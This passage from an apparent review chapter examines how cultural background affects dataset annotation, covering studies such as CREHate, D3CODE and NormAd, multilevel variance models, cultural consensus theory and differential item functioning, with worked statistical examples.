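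The categories mix honest differences of opinion with misunderstandings, so the 37.5% doesn't measure how many disagreements were differences of opinion. An annotator may label a sarcastic post differently because they missed the sarcasm, or because they noticed it and thought it made the insult worse. The coders had no information about any annotator's opinions. They assigned "personal bias" to posts on divisive topics such as politics and COVID-19 because bias was more likely there. A disagreement could easily get that code when a foreign annotator had simply never heard of a political party. Nobody asked the annotators why they had chosen their labels, so CREHate gives a fairly good idea of how often countries differ but a much poorer idea of why.

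### Relabelling an existing dataset

CREHate compares five new sets of labels, but a builder validating a finished dataset would compare new labels with old ones. *DIASAFETY-CC*, by Ajayi, Arcan and Buitelaar, does this for 1,095 short exchanges between a user and a chatbot. Under the existing labels, which the paper describes as coming from raters in Western culture, 46% of the exchanges were unsafe. Three volunteers from Nigeria and three from India relabelled them all, and 88% were unsafe under the new combined labels. Old and new labels matched on 55% of the exchanges. Given how often each set used "unsafe", chance alone would produce a match of about 47%, so kappa is only about 0.16.

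If culture caused all of this, it would be a far larger effect than in CREHate. There are several reasons to doubt that:

- Ajayi and colleagues counted an exchange as unsafe if three of the six volunteers said so, which means that every tie went to "unsafe".
- Classifiers, not people, had produced most of the original labels in two of the five categories, which together hold half the exchanges. One of these, unqualified expert advice, had the highest rate of disagreement, at 56%.
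- The volunteers had one-to-one training and had to write a reason for every label, which could have made them more alert to problems.
- Six people are too few to represent two countries, and the three Nigerians had a Fleiss' kappa of just 0.19 among themselves.

Some of the volunteers' reasons do suggest a difference in norms. They often marked a reply as unsafe because the chatbot had ignored a user's abusive language, and Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people in some cultures think bad behaviour should be confronted rather than tactfully ignored. But the overall figure also reflects changes in method, so it is a poor estimate of how much culture alone changes labels.

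### Offensiveness in 21 countries

*D3CODE* had far more participants and used the same procedure everywhere. It grouped 21 countries into eight regions, with more than 500 people per region, and used 4,554 English comments from a collection that other annotators had already labelled for toxicity. Half were chosen because the earlier annotators had probably disagreed about them, and most of the others mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation. Each person rated 35 comments from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive), and at least three people from every region rated each comment.

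*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, the same team's analysis of these ratings, reports significant differences between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Average ratings were lowest in Oceania and in a group made up of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80), and highest in Latin America (1.13) and the Arab countries (1.19). The differences remained when the researchers controlled for age, gender and socio-economic status, although only one at a time.

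Those gaps are small compared with the spread within each region. The largest, 0.39 points, is less than a third of a typical standard deviation within a region. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the total variation in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%.

The study also tested whether a clearer instruction would make the regions agree. Half of the participants read a note defining extremely offensive language as profane, rude or vulgar words meant to insult a person or group, while the other half used their own understanding. The F statistic, which compares variation between regions with variation within them, was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it. The definition seems to have narrowed the regional differences by about a fifth. It is not surprising that differences remained, since people still need a norm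 to decide what counts as "rude", and the note described only the top of the scale.

Some of the remaining difference may come from misreading. The comments were in English and the source was largely American, yet people in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose "I don't understand this message" about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and in the group that includes China. People in Ghana and Vietnam are unlikely to have understood these comments better than Canadians did, so some of them probably guessed instead of admitting that they were unsure.

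### Moral values

Each participant also completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which uses 36 statements to score six kinds of moral concern. Two of these, Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), helped to explain the regional differences.

The researchers then asked whether what matters is a person's own values or the values of their country. They split each person's Care score into two parts:

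Care score = average for the person's country + the person's deviation from that average

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* concludes that annotations depend mainly on individuals' own moral values and less on the norms of their countries. A person who scored one point above their country's average for Care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, a highly significant result. A one-point increase in the country average itself went with ratings 0.27 points higher, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.087). For Purity, the individual and country figures were both 0.05, and again only the individual one was significant.

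For Care, the figures don't support the claim that national values have less influence than individual values. The country effect was about twice as large per point as the individual effect. It was not statistically significant, largely because the study had 4,309 individuals but only 21 countries, too few for a precise estimate. The finding that individuals differ far more than countries do is secure, since it rests on the 39.5% and 2.9% shares.

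*D3CODE* compares moral values with region more directly, and its results are less favourable to moral values. The researchers sorted the participants into six clusters with similar moral scores, regardless of country. They then measured whether people agreed more with members of their own cluster or region than with everyone else, using a ratio in which 1 means no difference. One moral cluster had a ratio of 1.46, higher than any region's, but the other five ranged from 0.75 to 1.05. The regional ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.36, and six of the eight were significantly above 1. Region was the more dependable guide to who would agree with whom, though not a strong one. Even in the regions with the best internal agreement, the agreement coefficient was only 0.14.

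### Separating culture from age, gender and ethnicity

The South Africans in CREHate were much younger than the Americans, so a difference between the two countries could be a difference between generations. Separating such effects requires estimating them together. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) does this for eight datasets, the only ones found among 1,062 candidate records that reported both the demographics and the geographic background of the annotators.

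Saakyan and colleagues assigned each annotator to a cultural zone on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which two political scientists built from the World Values Survey. The map places countries on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. Its zones group countries by shared values and a common historical, economic or religious background rather than by geographic proximity, so the Philippines is in the Latin American zone. Where they could, they based the zone on where the annotator was born or had lived longest, because someone who has recently moved may not yet share local norms.

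Their statistical model treats each rating as a sum:

H_ij = β₀ + v_j + u_i + D_i + C_i + ε_ij

H_ij is the rating annotator i gives to item j. The last column shows how a hypothetical rating of 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4 could arise.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | The average rating in the dataset | 1.0 |
| v_j | Item effect: how much higher or lower people in general rate this item | +0.8 |
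| u_i | Annotator effect: how strict or lenient this person is across all items | +0.5 |
| D_i | Demographics: the typical shift for people of this age group, gender and ethnicity | −0.1 |
| C_i | Cultural zone: the typical shift for people from this zone | +0.2 |
| ε_ij | Whatever else affected this person's answer to this item | −0.4 |

For yes-or-no labels, a similar sum predicts the chance of a "yes". Such models are called multilevel because they allow for variation among both items and annotators.

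Saakyan and colleagues first fitted the model without the zone term and then added it. Suppose people from one zone are all a little stricter than average. Without the zone term, their shared strictness is counted as individual variation and increases the variance of the annotator effects u_i. Adding the term captures that strictness as a zone effect, so the variance of u_i falls. The size of the fall measures how much of the difference between annotators the zone explains beyond demographics. A significance test then checks whether the model's fit has improved by more than would be expected by chance.

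| Dataset | What annotators judged | Fall in annotator variance | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 18.5% | Yes |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 6.5% | Yes |
| *D3CODE* | Offensiveness of comments | 4.8% | Yes |
| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | 3.2% | Yes |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 2.1% | No |
| CREHate | Hate speech | 1.1% | Yes |
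| PRISM | Safety of chatbot conversations | 1.1% | Yes |
| DIVE | Safety of AI-generated images | −0.3% (a slight rise) | No |

Culture improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, and the average fall in variance across all eight was 4.64%. Without CulturalFrames, the average drops to 2.7%. The CulturalFrames result is also the hardest to interpret, because annotators from each country judged a different set of images. If one zone gave higher ratings for stereotyping, its annotators may have been stricter or its images may have been more stereotyped. PRISM has a similar problem, since its participants rated their own conversations. The best evidence comes from DICES-990, *D3CODE*, Severity and CREHate, which were designed to have people from different countries judge the same items. Their average fall is 3.9%. However, *D3CODE* has no data on ethnicity, so its cultural effect may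 include some ethnic differences.

The two exceptions have different explanations. In NLPositionality, 97% of the annotators came from a single cultural zone, so there was almost nobody to compare them with. Demographics did not significantly improve the predictions in that dataset either. DIVE's annotators were born in 50 countries, and their cultural zone helped to predict their ratings when it was the only factor in the model. The effect disappeared once Saakyan and colleagues added demographics. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that the annotators were ethnically diverse and all lived in Britain or the United States. Ethnicity and country of birth overlap a good deal there, so adding birthplace to a model that already includes ethnicity may not improve the predictions much. Years of living in the same two countries may also have made the annotators' norms more alike.

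### Whether culture matters beside individual differences

These results support a serious objection to recruiting annotators by culture. Country and region together explain less than 4% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, while individual differences explain ten times as much. Accounting for cultural zone typically reduces the variance between annotators by only a few per cent. Randomly mixed panels disagree almost as often as panels from different countries. On this view, a builder should hire more annotators, or a more varied group from one country, instead of spending money on recruiting abroad.

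The objection is right about averages, but a dataset consists of labels for particular items, and culture can have a small average effect while making a large difference to some of those labels. One reason is that the model gives each zone a single number, C_i, which raises or lowers that zone's ratings on every item by the same amount. Suppose people in one zone rate a joke about priests 3 and a joke about drunkenness 1, while people in another zone do the opposite. Both zones average 2, so C_i is the same for both and culture appears to explain nothing, although the zones disagree on both jokes. The disagreement ends up in ε_ij, together with carelessness and passing moods. The 2.9% for countries in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* has the same limitation, because it measures how strict each country is overall. CREHate may be an example of a small average effect with large differences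 on some items. Cultural zone explained only 1.1% of the variance between its annotators, yet at least one country's label differed on 44% of the posts, though chance accounts for much of that.

Majority voting is the other reason. Suppose 60% of people in one country consider a post hateful and 40% in another do. If half of the answers come from each country, the total variance of the yes-or-no answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two countries' averages are each 0.1 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between countries is 0.1² = 0.01. Country therefore explains 0.01 / 0.25, or 4%, of the variation in individual answers. The effect on the reference label is much larger:

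| Annotators on the panel | Chance of a "hate" label in the first country | In the second country |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 21 | 83% | 17% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

As each panel grows, the differences between individuals average out, but the difference between the countries remains. With 101 annotators each, the two countries' panels would almost always give opposite labels. Hiring more people from the first country would only make the builder more confident in a label that most people in the second country reject.

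If 90% of people in one country and 70% in the other consider a post hateful, large panels in both will label it "hate", despite the same 20-point gap. Culture changes the label only where opinion is fairly evenly divided or differs greatly between the countries. In *D3CODE*, one such comment asked whether "God's law" changes just because most Americans support adultery, abortion or same-sex marriage. The majority found it offensive in North America, Latin America, the Arab countries and the region made up of India and Singapore, but not in the other four regions. Some of those majorities may have consisted of only three people, so chance could have decided the result in a few regions. For safety datasets in general, Saakyan and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of items would count as unsafe for only one of the broad cultural groups they compared.

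Individual differences still matter a great deal when panels are small. If a builder has five Singaporeans relabel a dataset that five Americans labelled, many labels will change just because the annotators are different people, and the builder may mistake these changes for cultural differences. To tell how many are cultural, the builder would need a second American panel to label the same items. If the Singaporeans change more labels than the second American panel does, only the excess is evidence of a difference between the countries.

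## Telling ignorance of a norm from disagreement with it

When two countries' labels differ by more than chance, a dataset builder still has to find out whether one group lacked knowledge or the two groups disagreed. In CREHate, annotators from Singapore probably labelled the slur for Aboriginal Australians "non-hate" because they didn't recognise it, and the "holier than thou" remark about Malays "non-hate" because they disagreed that it was hateful. Only the label on the slur needs correcting.

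Researchers in other fields have faced similar problems. Anthropologists use cultural consensus theory to estimate how much each person knows about their culture. Test designers look for differential item functioning, where a question works differently for different groups.

### Estimating knowledge without an answer key

An anthropologist who asks people about local plants often knows neither the right answers nor who is well informed. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate both from the answers alone. People who know an answer will all give it, while people who don't will guess and match only by chance. The paper cites a study in which an anthropologist walked Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again, which suggests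 that they knew the plants.

The theory makes three assumptions:

- One answer key applies to everybody.
- Each annotator answers independently.
- All the items are equally difficult.

Let D_i be annotator i's competence, meaning the share of items to which they know the answer, and let L be the number of answer options. An annotator who doesn't know the answer picks an option at random, so:

P(i is right) = D_i + (1 − D_i) / L

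An annotator with a competence of 0.7 knows 70% of the answers. If each question has five options, they guess a fifth of the remaining 30% correctly, so they get 76% right in total.

Two annotators give the same answer if both know it, if one knows it and the other guesses it, or if both make the same guess. Adding up these possibilities gives:

P(i and j match) = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / L

A researcher can observe how often two annotators match. Calling that share M_ij and rearranging the formula gives the match corrected for guessing, which equals the product of the two competences:

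D_i D_j = (L × M_ij − 1) / (L − 1)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen label posts as hate or non-hate. Ana and Ben match on 78% of the posts, Ana and Chen on 74%, and Ben and Chen on 71%. With two options, the corrected matches are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Multiplying Ana's two figures and dividing by the third cancels out Ben and Chen:

D_Ana² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

Ana's competence is therefore 0.8. Ben's is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, and Chen's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. With more than three annotators, the equations outnumber the unknowns, so a computer finds the competences that fit them best.

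Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences estimated from the students' agreement with one another correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from their actual scores.

### Giving more weight to people who know

Competence can then determine how much each vote counts. With two options, the weight is the logarithm of the odds that the annotator is right:

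weight = ln[(1 + D_i) / (1 − D_i)]

| Competence | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.94 |
| 0.8 | 2.20 |
| 0.7 | 1.73 |
| 0.6 | 1.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 |

If Ben and Chen both disagree with Ana, they still win, because their combined weight is 3.12. But one annotator with a competence of 0.9 outweighs four with a competence of 0.3, whose combined weight is 2.48. The four would have won a simple majority vote.

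The method needs few people. When Romney and colleagues used only four of the students, two strong and two weak, they still recovered the right answer to 37 of the 40 questions. They calculate that settling 95% of true-or-false questions with 99% confidence takes nine people with an average competence of 0.7, or 23 people with an average competence of 0.5.

### Checking that there is one answer key

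If annotators hold different views, there is no single answer key to recover, and weighting their votes makes no sense. Romney and colleagues check for this using a table of corrected matches between every pair of people. Each eigenvalue of the table measures how much of the agreement one underlying pattern accounts for. If everyone is answering from the same key, the first eigenvalue should be several times the second, and each person's estimated competence should be positive. The students passed this check easily, with a first eigenvalue of 13.95 and a second of 2.71.

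Informants in a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases by whether they were contagious and by whether they called for "hot" or "cold" medicine. Their answers on contagion passed the check, but their answers on hot and cold medicine failed it. For contagion, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the next for 8%, and the average competence was 0.82. For hot and cold medicine, the first two patterns accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 informants had negative values. To test whether the informants belonged to two cultures, Romney and colleagues analysed the other 12 alone, but found no shared key there either. They concluded that the informants had no common set of beliefs about hot and cold medicine, although earlier writers had often assumed that such beliefs were part of the culture.

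If a dataset's labels look like the contagion answers, most of the disagreement probably comes from gaps in knowledge, and better-informed annotators will reduce it. If they look like the hot-and-cold answers, adding annotators will not produce one correct label. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) models an intermediate case, in which groups of people each have their own consensus, by estimating a separate answer key for each group.

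Builders of cultural datasets often assume a consensus. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* lists six benchmarks, including NormAd and Social Chemistry 101, that treat majority votes about norms or morals as the truth. It argues that disagreement is a basic part of cultural life, which these benchmarks dismiss as noise. The eigenvalue check doesn't fully resolve this problem, because it applies to a set of items as a whole. If annotators share an answer key for 95% of the posts, the dataset will probably pass even if they are deeply divided over the rest. Romney and colleagues themselves advise against relying heavily on the inferred answer to any particular question.

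### When outsiders look competent

A more serious weakness is that the theory assumes people guess when they don't know the answer. Annotators who don't know a norm often apply their own instead, and people from the same culture will then make the same mistake. This happened on a small scale in the students' test, where the method got one of the 40 answers wrong because most of the students believed that an actor named Burton had starred in *Spartacus*.

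When labels depend on cultural norms, many of them can be wrong together. Suppose eight outsiders and two people from China label 100 photographs of Chinese meals as polite or impolite. All ten are right about 60 of them. On the other 40, which include the upright chopsticks, the outsiders apply their own table manners and are all wrong. The corrected match is 1 within each group and 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 between the groups. The first eigenvalue is about 8.1, the second is 1.9, and every competence is positive, so the panel passes a check that requires the first eigenvalue to be three or four times the second. The estimated competence is close to 1 for the outsiders but only about a quarter for the Chinese annotators. Weighting the votes by competence therefore increases the outsiders' majority on the 40 photographs they mislabelled.

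With five annotators from each group, the eigenvalues are 6 and 4, and the check correctly fails. A builder who suspects a cultural split should therefore recruit similar numbers from each side before running the check. Even then, both groups have the same estimated competence, so the builder still has to know which annotators grew up with Chinese table manners.

Using language models as annotators carries the same risk. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) applied consensus theory to World Values Survey answers from ten models and from people in ten countries. On questions about science and technology, the models agreed among themselves more strongly than people did. Yet their consensus answer matched the human one on only 36% of the questions in ethnically diverse countries and 48% in more homogeneous ones. A builder with only the models' answers could easily have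 mistaken this agreement for knowledge. Pothugunta and Lalor warn against reading a high competence score, which indicates closeness to the majority, as better cultural knowledge.

*CAReDiO* (2025) relies on such agreement to create training data. It prompts language models to play different members of a culture and looks for their consensus, assuming that each model has learned enough about the culture. The consensus did better than the individual roles, so some errors evidently cancelled out. Errors that the models share would not cancel out, and models trained on similar text probably share many.

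### Comparing annotators who are equally strict

Cultural consensus theory estimates what annotators know, whereas differential item functioning (DIF) analysis is used to find unusual items. DIF analysis can detect differences that a single strictness score for each culture would hide, such as when two groups are equally strict on average but object to different jokes.

The method comes from educational testing. If pupils in one country do worse on a maths question than pupils in another, the question may be unfair to them, or they may be weaker at maths. To tell which, test designers compare pupils of equal ability. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if equally able pupils from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly.

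For offensiveness labels, a builder could match annotators on strictness, meaning how readily they call anything offensive. Suppose 75% of the annotators in country A are lenient and 25% are strict, while in country B it is the other way round. The table shows the percentage who mark each of two posts as offensive:

| | Lenient, A | Lenient, B | Strict, A | Strict, B | Everyone, A | Everyone, B |
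|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 70 | 32.5 | 57.5 |
| Post 2 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 40 | 32.5 | 32.5 |

Equally strict people treat post 1 the same way in both countries, and its total is higher in B only because B has more strict annotators. Post 2 shows DIF, since people in B are much less likely to mark it than equally strict people in A. The totals suggest the opposite, that post 1 divides the countries and post 2 doesn't. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on DIF, warns that comparing groups' total scores can lead to wrong conclusions about whether a test is fair.

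Strictness is usually a matter of degree, so researchers use a statistical model instead of two categories. In the version used by Wallin, Chen and Moustaki (2023), in *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items*, the log-odds that annotator i in group k marks post j would be:

a_j θ_i + d_j + δ_jk

Here θ_i is the annotator's strictness, d_j is how readily people in general mark the post, and a_j is how sharply the post separates strict annotators from lenient ones. The last term, δ_jk, is the extra shift for this group on this post, and if it is zero, the post has no DIF.

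### The need for trusted items

The labels alone don't determine all of these numbers. If annotators in B mark every post more often, they may be stricter in general, or each post may have its own shift for B, and both explanations fit the data equally well. Researchers therefore need to measure strictness on anchor items, which they trust to work the same way in every group. Wallin and colleagues call the search for differential item functioning (DIF) without anchors "ill-posed" unless researchers add another assumption, usually that only a few items behave differently. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) offers a test that works without known anchors, but it too requires a large enough share of items to be free of DIF.

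The anchors for a cultural dataset have to be culturally stable items, but a builder often runs the analysis to find out which items are stable. Poor anchors can also cause false alarms. If all the anchors are jokes about religion, and people in B take religion more seriously, the model will overestimate how strict they are in general. Ordinary posts will then seem to show DIF because people in B mark them less often than the model predicts.

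*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026), a large recent application to AI datasets, found DIF in many items. The study tested about 100 language models, instead of people, on two sets of questions translated from English. It measured whether each question became harder or easier in translation than the overall difficulty of the language would predict. The anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. Among the remaining questions, an average of 48.3% showed significant DIF relative to English in MGSM, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 31.8% did in Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Averaged over both sets, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points.

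Culture is unlikely to explain most of this, since arithmetic depends little on social norms. Translation errors and uneven training across languages are more plausible causes. For example, Global MMLU had its highest rate of DIF in Swahili, at 69%. The anchors are also open to question, because Dhar and colleagues chose them from the same data they were testing. Still, if a third to a half of the questions in a translated dataset can show DIF, it isn't safe to assume that only a few do.

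A related approach examines the annotators. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used Rasch models to compare nine language models with the people who had labelled a large hate speech dataset. Rasch models estimate separately how hateful a comment is, how demanding each survey question is and how high each rater's threshold is. The language models differed from the people in their thresholds and in how their ratings varied with the group a comment targeted. When the language models rated whether comments called for violence, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, which looks good. But agreement alone would not have revealed that the thresholds between the five answer options were out of order, so a higher rating did not reliably mean a more violent comment.

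DIF alone does not show that an item is biased. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, calls it a necessary but not sufficient condition for bias. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) searched 42,180 school test questions for words that predicted DIF. Many of the words belonged to minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. The paper suggests this may be why experts who review questions with DIF often can't say what is wrong with them.

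### An audit of video game labels

Pang, Cenatempo and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Cross-Cultural Consistency of Human-Annotated Labels for Recommendation Systems*, tried to separate culture from language in a working set of labels. They surveyed 5,174 Xbox players in 16 countries and nine languages. Players reported which of 11 popular games they had played in the past year, then chose which of 28 labels, such as "action", "cozy" or "zen", applied to each.

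Most of the respondents were in the United States, and the largest group was men aged 25 to 44. To correct for this, Pang and colleagues fitted a model that predicted each answer from the player's age, gender and country, then reweighted the predictions to match the actual mix of Xbox players. They left out one game and two countries with too few responses, so 280 combinations of a game and a label remained. They called a combination inconsistent if it met two conditions:

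- The estimated share of players who would apply the label had a standard deviation across countries of more than 5 percentage points.
- The share was above half in some countries and below half in others, so a majority vote would give different labels.

By this definition, 55 of the 280 combinations were inconsistent. For one action game, an estimated 59% of American players but fewer than 39% of South Koreans would say it was highly replayable. Players everywhere agreed that the game was not "zen". The count depends on the definition, and a looser one raised it to 132. Some estimates are also uncertain because they rest on very few people. For example, each game had between 4 and 18 respondents in Singapore.

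Pang and colleagues tested whether culture could explain the differences by measuring how far apart countries are on two of Hofstede's dimensions, tolerance of uncertainty and long-term orientation. Countries further apart tended to label the inconsistent combinations less similarly, with a rank correlation of about −0.4. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they picked those two dimensions for being the best predictors of labels in the same survey. The distance also doesn't explain their main example. Mexico and Argentina are very close on both dimensions, but the majority in Mexico would call the action game highly replayable and the majority in Argentina would not.

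For language, they compared people within the same country. Some bilingual players in Brazil, Germany, Mexico and Poland had taken the survey in English. Pang and colleagues matched them by age, gender and gaming experience with compatriots who had taken it in the local language. The table shows how many said that a certain action game made them feel amused or laugh:

| Country | Matched players | Surveyed in English | Surveyed in local language |
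|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 34 | 37% | 58% |
| Germany | 26 | 81% | 44% |
| Mexico | 16 | 44% | 22% |
| Poland | 16 | 25% | 88% |

Only the German and Polish differences were statistically significant. The groups were very small, and the players who answered in English belonged to a volunteer programme, so they may have differed from other players in ways the matching did not account for.

Translation doesn't seem to explain why some labels were inconsistent. Language had a significant effect on 36% of the inconsistent labels that Pang and colleagues tested, and on 34% of the consistent ones. Countries surveyed in English also disagreed about replayability. A majority would apply the label in the United States and Nigeria, but not in Singapore or South Africa.

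### Training on labels from many countries

Pang and colleagues then trained one simple model on American answers and another on answers from the other countries, and tested both on held-out answers from all the countries. They scored the models mainly by F1, which combines the share of true labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct.

| Labels | Training answers | F1 | Accuracy |
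|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | United States | 0.85 | 75.8% |
| Consistent | Other countries | 0.85 | 75.9% |
| Inconsistent | United States | 0.53 | 61.7% |
| Inconsistent | Other countries | 0.60 | 60.2% |

The paper concludes that more varied annotators improve predictions. F1 did rise on the inconsistent labels, but accuracy, the share of all answers predicted correctly, fell slightly. Both can happen only if the second model applied more correct labels than the first, but the increase in wrong labels was larger. Its F1 was also higher for American players, although it had not been trained on any. This is hard to explain by a better cultural fit, but would follow from a general tendency to apply labels more freely.

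The second model did capture some real differences between countries. It predicted that 39% of South Koreans and 52% of Nigerians would call the action game highly replayable, while the American model predicted about 56% for both. A model trained only on data from one country can't learn how others differ from it. Whether that makes global training better overall depends on how much harm a wrongly applied label does compared with a missing one.

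Pang and colleagues turn their method into an audit that other builders can follow:

1. Compare how often each country applies a label, after adjusting for differences in age, gender and similar factors.
2. Measure how much annotators within each country disagree.
3. If either step reveals a problem, look for an explanation in research on the cultures concerned and consult experts on them. A numerical index of cultural distance is not enough.
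4. Compare countries that used the original language of the labels. Any difference between them can't come from translation.
5. Compare countries that used translated labels with one another and with the rest.
6. Within each of those countries, randomly assign bilingual annotators to the original or the translated wording. A difference between the two groups suggests a translation problem.

### What only the annotators can explain

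The audit finds labels that need attention and can narrow down the cause, but it can't separate ignorance from disagreement. South Korean players may have understood "replayable" differently, or they may have understood it and found the game dull the second time, and the survey had no question to distinguish the two. Likewise, both CREHate posts could show DIF after a builder had matched the annotators on strictness, and the result wouldn't show that one involved an unfamiliar slur and the other a different opinion.

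A builder can find out more by asking annotators what they think a post means, telling them any fact they have missed, and asking for the label again. If most of the Singaporeans switch to "hate" once they learn that the word is a slur, their original label came from ignorance. If they keep "non-hate" for the remark about Malays after reading the Australians' reasons, they disagree. Annotators might also switch just to please the researcher, so it would be sensible to give some of them an irrelevant fact and see how many still change their label.

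This takes far more time per item than a statistical test, so it makes sense to use the tests to choose which items to ask about. But the tests will miss any item that every annotator on the panel has misunderstood in the same way.

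## Checking labels with people from the culture concerned

If everyone on a panel has misunderstood an item in the same way, only someone outside the panel can point out the mistake. When the mistake concerns a norm, that should be someone who has lived with the norm. A full procedure for having such people check a dataset has six steps:

1. Define the culture, by deciding whose norms the labels should reflect.
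2. Screen annotators for experience of that culture.
3. Train them on practice items and go over their answers.
4. Collect judgements from several annotators who work independently, can answer "unsure" and give reasons.
5. Keep or reject each item by a rule chosen in advance.
6. Review the rejected items to find out why they failed.

Most builders shorten or skip some of these steps, which allows particular kinds of error. Four datasets about social norms show how much practice varies. *NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) consists of pairs of images that differ in one culturally important detail. In one Japanese pair, a guest gives a plate painted with either three koi or four, and four is offensive because the Japanese word for it sounds like the word for death. *VIDEONORMS* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 15-second clips from American and Chinese television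 shows, labelled according to whether a character follows or breaks a norm. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge of everyday customs, such as what Singaporeans use to reserve a seat (a packet of tissues). *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains short stories based on etiquette rules from 75 countries, each ending with a question about whether someone behaved acceptably.

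| Dataset | Who checked | Judgements per item | Rule for keeping an item |
|---|---|---|---|
| NormViz | 212 people from the 16 countries covered | 3 | A majority agrees on the labels, the labels differ, and both images are usable |
| VideoNorms | 3 Americans and 3 Chinese | 3, plus 2 more after a split | All three agree, or four of five do |
| CulturalBench | 5 people for each of 45 countries and regions | 5 | At least four of five choose the same answer |
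| NormAd | 69 people from the United States, Mexico and India | 3, for 300 of the 2,633 stories | None, since the check only estimated quality |

### Who counts as an insider

CulturalBench's annotators had to be nationals of the country in question and to have lived mainly there before age 18, so they grew up with its customs. But someone who left Bangladesh at 18 and has spent 30 years in London would qualify, and might describe customs that have since changed.

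Varimalla and colleagues were stricter. They checked each person's country of residence, main language and first language, and whether the person identified with a single culture. They then trained each annotator on 20 items and reviewed the answers. Because the budget had to cover many items per person, they had only three people for each country. They acknowledge that this is too few to represent the United States or China.

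NormViz used Prolific's filters to select annotators by country and work record. Where it seemed relevant, Yerukola and colleagues also filtered by ethnicity, for example choosing East Asian annotators for China. That narrows the definition of the culture, since it could exclude Chinese citizens from some minorities, who may know different norms.

Annotators for NormViz also had to pass a test of five clear-cut image pairs by labelling both images correctly in at least four pairs. Someone guessing at random among the three possible labels for each image would pass less than once in a thousand attempts. The test is therefore good at excluding careless workers, and probably people who lied about where they came from. But it covers only five famous norms, so annotators who pass may not know the less familiar ones among the 1,140 in the final dataset.

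### Checking a norm against a text

NormAd took its norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource whose editors interview members of each community and have experts, religious leaders and academics review the results. GPT-4 then used these norms to write rules, the general values behind them, and stories that name no country. One Egyptian rule is that guests should leave a little food on the plate to show that there was plenty. In the story for this rule, Michael finishes everything, so the label is "no", meaning he did not behave acceptably.

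Rao and colleagues sampled 300 stories across all 75 countries and asked three annotators to check each one. The last two columns show how often the majority agreed with the dataset, and how well the annotators agreed with one another:

| Question | Majority agreed with dataset | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rule follow from the Cultural Atlas? | 86% | 0.60 |
| Does the value sum up the rule? | 93% | 0.52 |
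| Is the value relevant to the norms in the Cultural Atlas? | 76% | 0.71 |
| Is the story about the rule? | 90% | 0.45 |
| Given the story and the rule, is the label right? | 87% | 0.52 |

The average kappa was 0.56, but the annotators' task matters more here than their level of agreement. Someone in Mexico can confirm, without knowing anything about Egypt, that Michael broke the rule about leaving food. The check can catch a story that doesn't fit its rule, or a rule that GPT-4 made up. A majority of the annotators disagreed with 13% of the labels, which would be about 340 stories if the same rate held across the dataset. But if the Cultural Atlas is wrong about Egypt, or describes a custom that young Egyptians have dropped, all three annotators will approve the error.

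Rao and colleagues came closer to testing the norms themselves by asking nine graduate students, three each from India, China and South Korea, to judge stories from their own countries. Each group judged 12 stories, knowing only the country and the general value. The majority answers matched the dataset's labels 91.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but the test covered only 36 stories and left out the other 72 countries. The Indian students also often disagreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24).

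Some of NormAd's material later went through a more demanding check. Yerukola and colleagues started from 7,463 norm descriptions, 5,783 of them from NormAd, and had people from the country concerned judge the resulting images. These annotators were free to depart from the intended labels. Every pair was supposed to contain one neutral image, but in 14.6% of the final pairs, or about 480, the annotators decided that one image followed a norm and the other broke one, which meant overruling at least one of the intended labels in each pair.

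### Norms that are accurate but generic

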